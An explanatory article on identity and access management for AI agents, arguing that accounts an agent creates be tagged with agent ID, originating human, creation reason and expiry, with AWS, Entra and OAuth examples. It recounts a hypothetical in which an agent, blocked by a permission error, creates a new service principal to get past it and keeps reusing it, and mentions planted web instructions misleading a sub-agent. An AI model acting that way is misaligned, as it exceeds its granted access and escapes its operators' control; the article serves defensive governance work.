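# Tagging identities created by AI agents: agent ID, originating human, creation reason and expiry

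## What an agent-created identity is, and what the policy asks for

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as running commands, calling other programs and changing settings. Companies use agents to deploy software, manage cloud servers and answer support tickets. Some of that work requires permission to create accounts and keys on the company's systems, and an agent with that permission can create them in seconds as a step in another job. The accounts keep working after the job ends unless a person or program removes them.

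To keep track of accounts created by AI agents, the policy requires each one to be tagged at creation with four facts: which agent made it, which human's request led to it, why it exists and when it expires. The policy belongs to identity and access management, the branch of computer security that deals with who or what may do what on a system. Most of the policy's vocabulary is older than AI agents.

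### The vocabulary

An identity is an entry that a computer system recognises as an actor with permissions, such as an employee's user account. When the employee opens a file, the system looks up the account and checks its permissions before allowing or refusing the request. A credential proves an identity to the system. It can be a password, an access key, a certificate, or a token, which is a string of characters that the system issues after an earlier check and that usually stops working after a short time. One identity can have several credentials, so deleting one key leaves the account and any other keys working.

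Programs, like people, need identities. A service account is an identity for a program, such as the job that backs up a database every night. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, has a close equivalent called a "service principal", and security vendors call all of these "non-human identities". An access key is a credential for programs, typically an identifier paired with a secret. In many systems, these keys don't expire unless an administrator sets an end date.

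"Role" has two meanings. In Amazon's cloud, a role is an identity that has permissions but no password or permanent key. An authorized person or program takes on the role and receives temporary credentials. In Azure and many other systems, a role is only a set of permissions that an administrator assigns to an identity.

An OAuth client is an application registered with a service so that it can request access there. OAuth is the standard behind the screens on which a website asks for permission to read somebody's calendar. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OAuth as a set of specifications for generating, protecting and delivering authorisation tokens. When the client registers, it receives an identifier and often a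 secret, which it later presents to obtain tokens. The service, which may belong to another company, keeps the registration in its records.

A tag is a named value attached to an identity, such as "expiry: 17:00", that the systems managing the identity can read. Some products call tags "labels" or "attributes". A tag doesn't grant permissions, although administrators can write access rules that depend on tags. A tag stays with an account for as long as the account exists, whereas a log entry about the account's creation sits in a separate store among millions of others, and the company may delete it after some months.

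### Given, borrowed and created identities

An agent may act under an identity that somebody gave it, one it borrows from a user, or one it has created. Discussions of "agent identity" often don't distinguish between these, and most published guidance covers only the first two.

A given identity is one the organisation sets up so that the agent can work. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries tell developers to build each agent as a distinct actor with its own keys or certificates. A given identity can be short-lived. According to Auth0, which sells login software, an agent that answers a single query may exist only for that task, and the application that uses the agent creates its identity on demand. This identity still counts as given because the application, not the agent, created it.

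An agent uses a borrowed identity when a user gives it a password or runs it on a laptop under the user's own account. The agent can then do everything the account allows. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people giving their credentials to agents has quickly become common. They object that this leaves gaps in accountability, because the agent can impersonate the user. With OAuth, the user can instead delegate part of their access to the agent's own client without sharing the password.

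A created identity is one that the agent itself creates. The agent may create it for its own use, for a program it is installing, or for a sub-agent, which is a second agent it starts to handle part of the job. An identity created for a sub-agent is a created identity for the first agent and a given identity for the second. The policy applies because an agent created the identity, so the identity needs the four tags no matter who uses it.

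### How an agent comes to create an identity

This can happen without an attacker, or even an instruction to create anything. Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, imagines a company that deploys an agent in Azure to reduce its cloud bill. At first the agent can only read billing data and monitoring logs, and it suggests savings. The results look promising, so the developers let it act on its suggestions by stopping or shrinking under-used virtual machines and updating the cost reports. Through a misconfiguration, they also let it change access policies.

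The agent then gets a permission error on some of the machines and databases. A cautious program would stop and notify the developers, but the agent requests more permissions from Azure's identity service, creates a new service principal, finishes the task under that identity and leaves it in place. The developers did not know they had given the agent this power, so nobody had written code to clean up after it. The agent does the same on later tasks. Eventually it starts to reuse the old service principals because that is more efficient, and identities created for one task become permanent.

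The scenario is a hypothetical illustration, though a plausible one given the permissions it assumes. Dern wrote it for Oasis Security, a company that sells software for managing non-human identities, and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, republished it in March 2025. The article also claims that one misconfigured agent can generate dozens of privileged identities a day, but gives no measurement to support this. Dern concedes that narrower permissions would have prevented the sequence, so the case primarily supports least privilege, the principle that an identity should have only the permissions its task requires. Tagging becomes useful when an agent has a legitimate need to create identities or, as here, can create them because of a mistake in its permissions.

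Leftover identities matter partly because other software can find them. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with strictly limited authority may still come across orphaned credentials, which nobody is responsible for anymore, and use them to gain more access. A service principal left over from one run could therefore give a later, unrelated run more access.

There seems to be no public count of identities that agents have created. The nearest figures come from Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), a survey report released in January 2026. Fewer than a quarter of organisations reported a documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, and more than 16% said that they do not track the creation of new ones. The accompanying press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks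 Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), puts the share without such a policy at 78%. It also gives some idea of how the work gets done:

| How organisations create and remove AI-related identities | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully automated | 14% |
| Partly automated | 41% |
| Entirely by hand | 27% |

CSA ran the survey online in August and September 2025 and received 383 responses from IT and security professionals. Oasis commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while CSA's analysts analyzed the responses. Oasis has a commercial interest in the finding that companies manage these identities badly, so a second survey with a different sponsor would be a useful check, though this interest doesn't make the numbers wrong.

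The survey records what people in these jobs believe about their own organisations, which may differ from what an inspection of their systems would find. Respondents may overstate how well their organisations track new AI identities, because they may not know about the ones that the tracking misses. A larger problem is how respondents defined an AI identity. When asked what counts as one, most chose service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots. An organisation could give every chatbot a well-documented account and still not know what those chatbots create. The 78% is therefore decent evidence that written rules were rare in the autumn of 2025, but the survey doesn't estimate how many agent-created identities exist.

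### The four fields

The policy requires the following tags on every identity that an agent creates.

| Field | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Agent ID | Which agent, in which run, created this identity? |
| Originating human | Whose request or standing instruction led to its creation? |
| Creation reason | What is the identity for? |
| Expiry | When does it end? |

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and it has its own identifier. The originating human may be several steps removed from the identity's creation if one agent passed the work to another. That person may also differ from the sponsor, who is currently answerable for the agent or identity. If an engineer asks for something in March and changes teams in June, the engineer remains the originating human and whoever takes over becomes the sponsor.

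Tags have no effect until a control reads them. The two main controls are a creation check and a sweep. The creation check accepts or refuses each request to create an identity, and under this policy it refuses any request that is missing any of the four fields. The sweep is a scheduled job that finds identities past their expiry date and disables or deletes them.

### Whether anybody requires this

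No standards body or government agency appears to have published a rule with exactly these four fields, but the policy combines established practices. Administrators have long tagged cloud resources with an owner and a purpose, and temporary credentials with built-in end dates are routine. Microsoft already tells its customers to put a form of tag on agents. Its *Create Custom Security Attributes for Agent and Resource Classification* describes these attributes as the main way access rules distinguish between agents at scale. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has a framework for governing agents as auditable identities with a managed life cycle. Both concern the agent's own identity, and neither amounts to the four-field rule.

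NIST has come closest to asking the question officially. Booth and colleagues took comments on their concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. They asked which metadata (descriptive data of the sort a tag records) is essential for an AI agent's identity, and whether it should be fixed or ephemeral, by which they mean "task dependent". These questions, too, are about the agent itself. For an identity that an agent creates, the choice is less stark, because metadata can depend on the task and still be fixed. The agent, the human and the reason all come from one task, but they describe a past event, so they shouldn't need to change later. The expiry date may need to change, because work can overrun.

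SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, proposed that the metadata should cover the owning organisation, the agent's hardware and software context, its authorised capabilities, and its delegation chain back to a responsible legal person. A delegation chain is the sequence of humans and agents through which the authority for an action passed. The responsible legal person resembles the originating human in the four-field policy, but can be a company, whereas the policy requires an individual.

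NIST received more than 600 responses. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has released a summary of them, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "AI". Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports on a conference talk by Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme. He said respondents disagreed on whether agents need new standards or gradual changes to existing ones, with more favouring gradual change.

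The August post by Fisher and Galluzzo also draws on those comments and answers part of what the concept paper asked. Fisher and Galluzzo write that an agent should have its own unique identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it, and that a short-lived agent should have short-lived credentials. The post does not list essential metadata. In October NIST followed it with ten principles, published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets make every agent traceable to whoever launched it and keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The tenets agree with the general direction of the four-field policy, but a design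 principle for agents is less specific than a required tag on a service account that an agent created.

The six-agency guidance that CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced on 1 May 2026 leaves the same gap. It acknowledges that agents can start sub-agents and that operators may be unable to see the resulting chains of delegation. It recommends that operators keep a trusted registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key not in the registry. Applied strictly, that rule would block some agent-created keys, but the guidance does not address the accounts, access keys or OAuth clients that an agent may create in other systems.

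One line in it comes close to the four-field policy. The agencies tell organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, or from starting unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The timer corresponds to the expiry field, and a recorded grant chain would contain the information needed for the agent ID and originating human. The agencies don't ask for a creation reason, and it is unclear whether a timer and a record would make unapproved delegation acceptable. An organisation could cite this line as official support for three of the four fields, with the qualification that it concerns delegation between agents, not account creation.

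### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an engineer (user ID u-4821) asks a build agent to move a reporting database to a new server. The agent starts run r-317. At 09:00 it creates role A, an Amazon-style role that other programs can take on. In the early afternoon it hands part of the job to a sub-agent, which works under role A in run r-318.

| Time | Run | What the run creates |
|---|---|---|
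| 09:00 | r-317 | Role A, which expires at 17:00 |
| 13:30 | r-318 | Service account B |
| 13:30 | r-318 | Access key C, a credential of B |
| 13:40 | r-318 | OAuth client D, registered with an outside vendor |

Role A is simple to tag. Its agent ID names the build agent and run r-317, its originating human is u-4821, its reason is the database move, and its expiry is 17:00. Service account B is harder to tag because a log of its creation might record only its parent identity, which is the identity whose permissions the agent used to create it. That parent is role A, but the agent that made B is the sub-agent in run r-318. The originating human is still u-4821, because the delegation chain runs from the engineer through r-317 to r-318. The engineer asked only for the database move and may not know that B exists. Key C is a credential, not an identity, so the four fields belong on B.

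Role A expires at 17:00. Its expiry does not affect service account B, which has its own permissions and a working key. Client D's registration is in the vendor's records, which the company's own sweep does not cover.

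## The agent ID: recording which agent made the identity

An administrator who finds service account B a month after the database move will want to know which agent made it. An agent ID of just "build agent" would not help her much, because the company may run that agent hundreds of times a month. "Which agent" can mean a product, a model version, a configured agent, a run or a sub-agent, and the policy has to specify one.

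### What "which agent" can mean

The product is the software the company bought or wrote, such as a coding assistant used by several teams. A configured agent is that product with particular instructions, tools and permissions, like the build agent. The model version identifies the underlying AI model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the model, the configured agent and the running process. It notes that one configuration can run as thousands of processes at once, and that two deployments of the same model count as one at the model level even if they behave differently.

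| The agent ID gives only | What an investigator still cannot tell |
|---|---|
| The product | Which team's agent it was, and what instructions and permissions it had |
| The model version | Which product or agent used the model, since many can share it |
| The configured agent | Which task led to the identity, and what else came out of that task |
| The main agent's run | Whether the main agent or one of its sub-agents created the identity |
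| The sub-agent's run | Which run started the sub-agent, unless a record links the two |

The run identifier is most useful when something has gone wrong. Suppose the build agent and its sub-agents left 800 identities behind in a month, and the sub-agent in run r-318 followed instructions that an attacker had planted on a web page. If the tags named only the build agent, all 800 identities would be suspect, but tags with the run identifier would narrow the search to service account B and OAuth client D.

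Other questions call for a coarser level. If a vendor updated its model and agents then began creating more accounts, the administrator would want a list of every identity made under the new version. She can get that list from run identifiers if the company keeps a register of runs. The entry for r-318 would give the configured agent, the product, the model version, the start time and the run that started it, r-317. She could not identify the run from a product name alone. The agent ID should therefore contain the identifier of the run that created the identity, with a sub-agent's run counted separately from the main agent's.

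This makes the tag depend on the register. If the company deletes run records after 90 days and service account B survives for two years, "r-318" becomes meaningless. Putting the agent's name in front, as in "build-agent:r-317", takes little effort and leaves the agent identifiable after the records are gone. A run identifier also helps little when the run has no natural end. An agent that watches servers for six months under one identifier is hardly easier to investigate than an agent with none, so the company would have to start a new identifier for each task or each day.

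### Where the idea came from

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is a precedent for the two-part form. It proposed an identifier with one part shared by all copies of a system and another unique to an "instance", which was roughly one chat session, comprising a user and a history of interaction. The paper compared this identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance record as well as to facts about the model. Facts about an AI system in general are not enough because its instances can behave differently due to a user's instructions, an attacker or a malfunction.

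Existing identifiers were too coarse to record which agent made an identity. A user account separates one person's activity from another's, but not two sessions the same person has open. An API token, which a program presents to an online service, usually identifies a user or a device, and only to that service.

The agent ID was meant to let outsiders trace and stop a particular agent. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can revoke the agent's token, but the agent can move on to other services, and the token doesn't give the forums a shared way to identify it. With a shared ID, the company running the agent would receive several reports about the same instance and could shut it down. In another case, an agent starts sub-agents, possibly through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. Each sub-agent's ID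 links to the ID of its "ancestor", so the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues conceded that the police could probably also trace them through internet addresses, and that the IDs might only save time.

They also worked out when an identifier should change, and their rules suit runs well. A reloaded session keeps its ID, while a session that branches off from an earlier point gets a new ID with a link to its ancestor. By the same logic, the build agent would keep the identifier r-317 after a pause, but would need a new, linked identifier if somebody sent it back to an earlier step to try a different approach. The links are easy to break, because a user can copy the text of one session into a new one and the company running the AI system may not notice that the two are related.

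A year later, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, applied the idea to agents that act on other systems. Their definition of an instance includes the agent's tools and memory as well as its history, and they compare the agent ID to a process ID, the number an operating system uses to tell running programs apart. They meant the ID to show an agent's certifications to anyone dealing with it, help investigators after an incident, and let somebody restrict one harmful agent without affecting the others. They explain that OAuth tokens cannot do this, partly because the tokens cannot connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

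According to the 2025 paper, agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. This is a serious obstacle between companies, but not for a company tagging its own accounts, because it both writes and reads the identifiers. In the running example, the obstacle affects only client D, which is registered with an outside vendor. Both papers attach the identifier to the agent and its communications, and the related entities they discuss are other AI systems, not accounts or keys. The four-field policy instead puts the identifier on the account the agent created, where an administrator can read it after the agent has stopped.

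### Agent roles in AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, tells customers how to keep agents apart from people and from each other. The procedure in AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* includes these steps:

1. The company looks for roles that agents and people share, and gives each type of agent its own role. The names follow a pattern, so the build agent's role might be "agent-role-build".
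2. An administrator adds two tags to the role, "PrincipalType: Agent" and "AgentName: build".
3. A rule covering the whole organisation stops any identity with the agent tag from taking on a role meant for human operators. Without this rule, an agent could act under a person's role and its actions would look like that person's.
4. When an agent takes on a sub-agent's role, it puts its own identifier in the session name. A session is one period of using a role, and its name appears in CloudTrail, the AWS log of activity in an account.
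5. An agent that acts for users also gets a "workload identity" in AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. AgentCore uses it to issue tokens that identify both the agent and the user.

The role name and the tags identify a configured agent. Only the session name can identify a particular run, but AWS asks for agent identifiers there, so the company has to add the run identifier itself. AWS says the tags appear in CloudTrail mainly for administrative calls made with session tags, and advises investigators to search by role name first and use the tag as a secondary filter.

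Session names don't connect agents that pass messages through AgentCore, because each agent there works under its own role and none takes on another's. For these cases, AWS recommends a correlation identifier, a value that travels with the messages. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions*, investigators can reconstruct a request that crosses several agents only if one identifier follows it from end to end. Runs r-317 and r-318 would share a correlation identifier because both serve the engineer's request. It belongs in the register of runs beside the run identifier, which is still needed to tell the two runs apart.

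AgentCore keeps its workload identities in a directory, which AWS's *Understanding the agent identity directory* describes as the authoritative registry for an account. For each entry, AWS lists metadata including a name, a resource identifier and the times of creation and last update, but nothing that identifies a run. Role A would not be in the directory, because a workload identity is separate from any role. AWS's steps also don't copy the agent's name onto roles that the agent creates. Either the build agent has to write its ID on role A when it creates the role, or the company needs a control that does so.

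### Blueprints in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra, a service for managing identities, identifies agents at two levels. A blueprint is a template for one kind of agent, and an agent identity is the account that a particular agent uses. In an example from Microsoft, a company has a blueprint called "Sales Assistant Agent", and five of its sales teams each deploy an agent from it. Each agent has its own identity, but an administrator can apply a policy to all five, or disable them all, in one operation.

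Microsoft's *Create agent identities in agent identity platform* sets out how a program creates an agent identity:

1. The company first adds the blueprint to its tenant, which is its own directory within Entra. Entra then creates a "blueprint principal" to represent the blueprint there.
2. A web service uses the blueprint's client ID and credentials to get a token.
3. The service sends Entra a creation request with a display name, the blueprint's ID and any sponsors.
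4. Entra creates the agent identity and gives it a unique object ID.

According to Microsoft, a blueprint can do nothing in the tenant except create and remove agent identities; Entra logs each creation under the blueprint principal and records the ID of the application that created the identity in a read-only field on it. Agent identities have no credentials of their own. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for the identities, so disabling it locks out every agent made from it.

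Microsoft recommends one identity per agent, so the object ID identifies a configured agent, such as the one for South American sales, across all its tasks. To distinguish runs, a company could create a new agent identity for each one, but writing the run identifier in a tag is simpler. Outside Microsoft's own platforms, a management system that uses application-only permissions can have no more than 250 agent identities per blueprint. At 20 runs a day, it would reach that limit in under two weeks unless it deleted old identities.

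In an older FAQ, Microsoft told administrators that audit logs did not distinguish agent identities by default, and that they should look up object IDs to find each identity's type. Microsoft's newer documentation describes a field that marks each party to a logged event as an agent identity, a blueprint or not an agent, and another that gives the blueprint's ID.

These fields would help with the Azure agent in Dern's scenario, which created an ordinary service principal to get past a permission error. If the agent had been using an Entra agent identity, the log entry would show that an agent had created a non-agent identity, and an administrator could search for that combination. The two fields would not identify which run of the agent created it, so the tag would still have to record that.

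### Why shared accounts defeat the field

All of this assumes that each agent has its own identity. Suppose a build agent, a testing agent and a cost-cutting agent share one service account, "svc-automation", and one of them creates a role. The log shows only that svc-automation created it. If the platform fills in the agent ID from the account that made the request, roles created by all three agents get the same value. If the agents write the value themselves, nobody can use the log to check it, and a hijacked agent could enter another agent's name. Disabling the account to stop the agent at fault would also stop the other two. AWS lists sharing one account among several agents as a common mistake.

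The mistake is widespread, judging by a survey that CSA ran in January 2026 and published in March. Baron (2026), who wrote up the results, reports how organisations represent an agent when it performs an action:

| Identity the agent acts under | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity of its own | 36% |
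| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to well over 100% because many organisations use more than one arrangement. Otsuka and colleagues cite a similar figure, 45.6%, for organisations that run agents on shared API keys, so the result for shared accounts is at least not an outlier.

The survey's better-known figure is in its press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which says that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Baron's wording is that 68% could not "very clearly" distinguish the two, so the figure covers everyone who did not choose the most confident answer, including people who can usually tell. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that started them, although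 only 25% agreed strongly.

The sample was also small, at 228 responses, and 18% reported no use of AI agents. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 68% is therefore not a safe estimate of the share of organisations that cannot see what their agents do. The 32% who said they can distinguish very clearly between actors is a more useful figure, because an agent ID is reliable only where the company can already tell one actor from another, and most respondents did not claim full confidence that they could.

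### The parent identity

The parent identity, under which the agent makes its creation request, is worth recording beside the agent ID. The platform can supply it without relying on the agent, because it has to check that identity's permissions before accepting the request. Entra records a link of this kind in a read-only creator field. To prevent a repeat, an administrator may need to change the software that acted, found through the agent ID, or the permissions that allowed the action, found through the parent identity.

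In the running example, the build agent's given identity is agent-role-build. The sub-agent registered client D with an administrator's token for the vendor's service. Role A had permission to read that token from the company's store of secrets.

| Item | Agent ID | Parent identity |
|---|---|---|
| Role A | build-agent:r-317 | agent-role-build |
| Service account B | sub-agent:r-318 | Role A |
| Access key C | No tag of its own; see B | No tag of its own; see B |
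| OAuth client D | sub-agent:r-318 | The administrator's account at the vendor |

For service account B, the agent ID identifies the run that created it, and the parent value links B to role A and then to agent-role-build. Tracing B through role A works only if the company keeps role A's tags after deleting the role. The parent value should also be an identifier that the platform never reuses, since somebody could later create a different role with the same name.

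An administrator who finds access key C in use can learn from B's tags which run created B, but not which program is now using the key. The tags could also mislead her about a key's origin. If another run added a second key to B the following week, B's agent ID would still be r-318, and only the creation log would show where the second key came from.

Client D is harder to trace to an agent because the chain of permissions passes through a human's account. The vendor's records would show the administrator registering D, with no sign of an agent. Unless the vendor lets customers store an agent ID with the registration, the company has to rely on its own log, which might show a session of role A reading the administrator's token shortly before 13:40.

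## The originating human: recording whose request led to it

The originating human field for OAuth client D should name u-4821, the engineer whose request started run r-317. If the company filled the field from whichever account requested the client, it would name the vendor's administrator, who never asked for the database move.

### Four people who may differ

If the company also requires a change manager to approve any plan in which an agent creates roles, both the engineer and the change manager are connected to the new identities.

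| Person | Connection to the work | In the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Originating human | Asked for it | The engineer, u-4821 |
| Approver | Allowed it to go ahead | The change manager |
| Sponsor | Answers for the agent or identity now | The head of the platform team |
| System owner | Answers for the system it affects | The finance manager in charge of the reporting database |

Only the originating human belongs in this field. The company can find the approver in the change ticket, the sponsor in its register of agents and the system owner in its inventory of systems. Without the tag, the link from service account B to the engineer exists only in the run's records, which the company may delete. The engineer can also tell an administrator whether the work still needs B and whether anybody wanted it in the first place, which are the questions an administrator is most likely to ask about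 it.

An approver is a poor substitute for the originating human because approval can be close to automatic. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who receive frequent authorisation prompts may approve them without proper review. But if the agent proposed the work, the approver becomes the originating human. Dern's cost-cutting agent began by suggesting savings, and a developer who accepted one of those suggestions would have been the first person to ask for the work.

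The sponsor and the originating human need separate fields, because the sponsor changes when people move and the originating human does not. If the two shared a field and an administrator overwrote the engineer's number after the engineer changed teams, the company would lose the record of who asked. If nobody changed it, warnings about B would go to someone no longer involved with it. The company can store the sponsor on each identity as an editable tag or look it up in the register of agents. A lookup is easier to maintain, since one correction in the register covers every identity the agent made.

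### Passing the human's identity from agent to agent

The sub-agent that created service account B got its task from the build agent, not from the engineer, so the build agent had to pass along the engineer's number, u-4821, with the task. If the build agent included the number in its instructions, the sub-agent could copy it wrongly or an attacker could replace it. Putting the number in a signed token is safer because the service that receives the token can detect a change.

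Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out a standard way to do this. Their document, also known as RFC 8693, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In the database move, the exchange could work as follows:

1. The engineer signs in. The company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the build agent a token with u-4821 as the subject and run r-317 as the actor.
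2. The build agent passes this token to the sub-agent along with the task.
3. The sub-agent sends the token back to the authorisation server, together with a second token that proves its own identity.
4. The server checks both and issues a new token, which the sub-agent presents when it asks for service account B.

The new token would contain these claims, as the standard calls the statements in a token:

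```
{
  "aud": "cloud-identity-service",
  "sub": "u-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent:r-318",
    "act": {
      "sub": "build-agent:r-317"
    }
  }
}
```

The "aud" claim identifies the service that should accept the token, and the first "sub" identifies the person the agents are acting for. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies an earlier actor. With more hand-offs, the earliest actor would be the most deeply nested. A real token would also include its issuer and an expiry time.

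Under the standard, a server deciding whether to allow a request may consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors in the history are "informational only". The server could therefore refuse to create B because u-4821 lacks permission or because it does not trust r-318, but not because r-317 is an earlier actor. If an attacker had hijacked r-317, the company would have to stop the authorisation server from issuing further tokens to that run and its sub-agents. The server may still record r-317 in a log or a tag, because that is not an access decision. For the four fields, the server can take the originating human from the top-level subject and the agent ID from the current actor.

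A company can't assume that every exchanged token will contain the chain. The authorisation server controls whether the chain is included, and it can't include it if the sub-agent sends the engineer's token without also sending its own. The resulting token identifies the engineer but has no agent ID, so the receiving service can't distinguish the sub-agent from the engineer. The standard's term for this is impersonation.

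The standard also has no common rules for checking that a chain is complete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways for servers to preserve, disclose and validate a chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that different kinds of token lack a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a human. Both are drafts that may change or lapse.

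For now, the nested claim is most reliable where one company controls every server that issues the tokens. Similarly, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that OAuth in general works well for agents inside a single organisation but may fall short when they cross between organisations or act with a lot of autonomy.

### Source identity in AWS

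In AWS, a role session can carry a source identity, a short string that identifies the person or application behind the session. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change it during the session once it is set, and it persists if the session takes on another role, which AWS calls role chaining. CloudTrail records it with the actions taken in the session.

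In the database move, the program that launches the build agent would open a session of agent-role-build with u-4821 as the source identity and r-317 in the session name. When the sub-agent takes on role A from that session, the session name changes to include r-318, but the source identity remains u-4821. The log entry for B's creation would then contain both the run's ID and the human's. Alibaba Cloud offers the same feature, and one reason it gives for using it is that session names may change at each step of a chain, which makes them unreliable for finding the original operator.

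Each step of the chain needs the "sts:SetSourceIdentity" permission in both the permissions policy of the identity taking on the next role and that role's trust policy, which controls who may take it on. If the permission is missing from either policy, the request fails. The build agent therefore has to write the permission into role A's trust policy when it creates the role, or the sub-agent will not be able to use the role. AWS also rejects attempts to change the source identity partway along the chain.

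These rules protect the value after it is set, but AWS does not control what the value is. An agent that opens the first session itself could enter any employee's number, and the false value would persist. The launching program should set the value after checking who the user is, and the trust policy of agent-role-build should accept sessions only from that program. Administrators can also restrict the permitted values. In one of AWS's examples, only sessions whose source identity is one of two senior developers can take on a role with access to a critical production resource.

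CloudTrail logs do not record the source identity when an AWS service acts on an employee's behalf.

A source identity also stops being available once B starts work, because it belongs to a role session, and a program that uses access key C acts as B directly, without a role session. Similarly, the OAuth token identifies u-4821 in the request to create B but not in anything B does later with its own key. Either mechanism can supply the engineer's number when B is created, but something still has to write it on B as a tag.

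### What a delegation token adds

A token with u-4821 as its subject shows whom the authorisation server regarded as the user, but not what the engineer agreed to. To provide evidence of that, South and colleagues propose a three-token framework based on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth.

| Token | What it contains | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the user, signed by the login provider | Which user the login provider authenticated |
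| Agent-ID token | The agent's identifier and, optionally, its capabilities, limitations and links to other AI systems | Which agent is acting |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, limits on the agent's authority, and conditions such as an expiry time | That this user authorised this agent within those limits |

The first is the token that everyday logins already use, and the delegation token is the new part. The user signs the delegation token digitally to prevent forgery, and it can refer to the other two by their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from their contents. A service that receives it can therefore check that nobody has attached the engineer's authorisation to a different agent.

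For service account B, the delegation token would prove that the engineer authorised the build agent to move the database, but not that the engineer wanted a new account, unless the limits mentioned creating one. A company could make the authorisation more informative by adding a line on whether the agent may create identities.

The hand-off to the sub-agent would need its own record. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent return a structured list of the permissions it understands it has, which the user or the first agent would then approve and log. The engineer's approval would be better evidence here, because the build agent could approve something the engineer would have refused.

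### Requests with no single clear author

Many runs start without anyone requesting them at the time. If an agent replaces test certificates at 02:00 every night, the originating human is the person who gave the standing instruction to do so. If a colleague later changes what the job does, identities created from then on should carry the colleague's number. A prefix, as in "standing:u-4821", would let an investigator see that the person gave the instruction in advance, perhaps a year earlier, and may not remember it.

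Runs triggered by events are similar, but they can involve a second person. For example, a customer's support ticket might lead an agent to create a temporary account. The customer triggered the run but has no authority over the company's accounts and isn't in its staff directory, so the field should name the employee who instructed the agent to handle tickets. The register of runs can hold the ticket number.

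South notes that one agent can alternate between working independently and acting for a user, so the company has to record the originating human for each run instead of assigning one to the agent permanently.

Requests from a group are harder to represent. According to South, no popular protocol supports an agent that several people share, because OAuth and OpenID Connect assume an individual user. If four engineers discuss the database move in a chat channel and one of them tells the agent to go ahead, the tag should name that engineer. A tag with the channel's name would give an administrator four people to ask, or the wrong people if the membership had changed. The run's record can keep the discussion.

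This choice also helps when members of a channel have different permissions. If the engineer who gave the go-ahead had no right to create service accounts, the tag on B would help an investigator notice that the agent had created one on the engineer's behalf.

### Traceability and blame

The tag can be accurate even when the person it names did not want the identity created. Suppose again that run r-318 created B because it followed instructions that an attacker had planted on a web page. B's originating human would still be u-4821, because the engineer's request led to the run. The signatures on the tokens would be valid, the source identity would match, and the delegation token would show a genuine authorisation.

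The company rarely knows the attacker's name in this case, but it should not leave the field blank, since that would look like a tagging failure. The tag still gives the administrator someone to ask. If the engineer replies that the move did not need a second account, the administrator has a reason to examine everything else r-318 did. South and colleagues accept that planted instructions can lead a model beyond what its user intended. They rely on fixed limits on the agent's access to contain the damage, because those limits hold even if an attacker has deceived the model.

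For the same reason, the field records where the request entered the company's systems, not who was at fault. Responsibility for B might lie with whoever gave role A permission to create accounts, a change manager who approved the plan too quickly, or the attacker alone.

Naming an employee doesn't automatically move legal responsibility away from the company either. South and colleagues describe a dispute in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The judge disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's digital infrastructure. The dispute was not between an employer and an employee, so it is only loosely relevant to how a company should treat its engineers.

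If the originating-human field were also used to assign blame, it would become less accurate. Engineers who expect punishment for anything an agent does in their name have an incentive to start agents from shared accounts or a colleague's scheduled jobs.

### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft Entra has a built-in field for the sponsor. Microsoft separates an agent's owner, who manages its settings and credentials, from its sponsor, who decides whether the business still needs it. Owners are optional, but Entra requires at least one sponsor for every new agent identity or blueprint. It fills the field in different ways:

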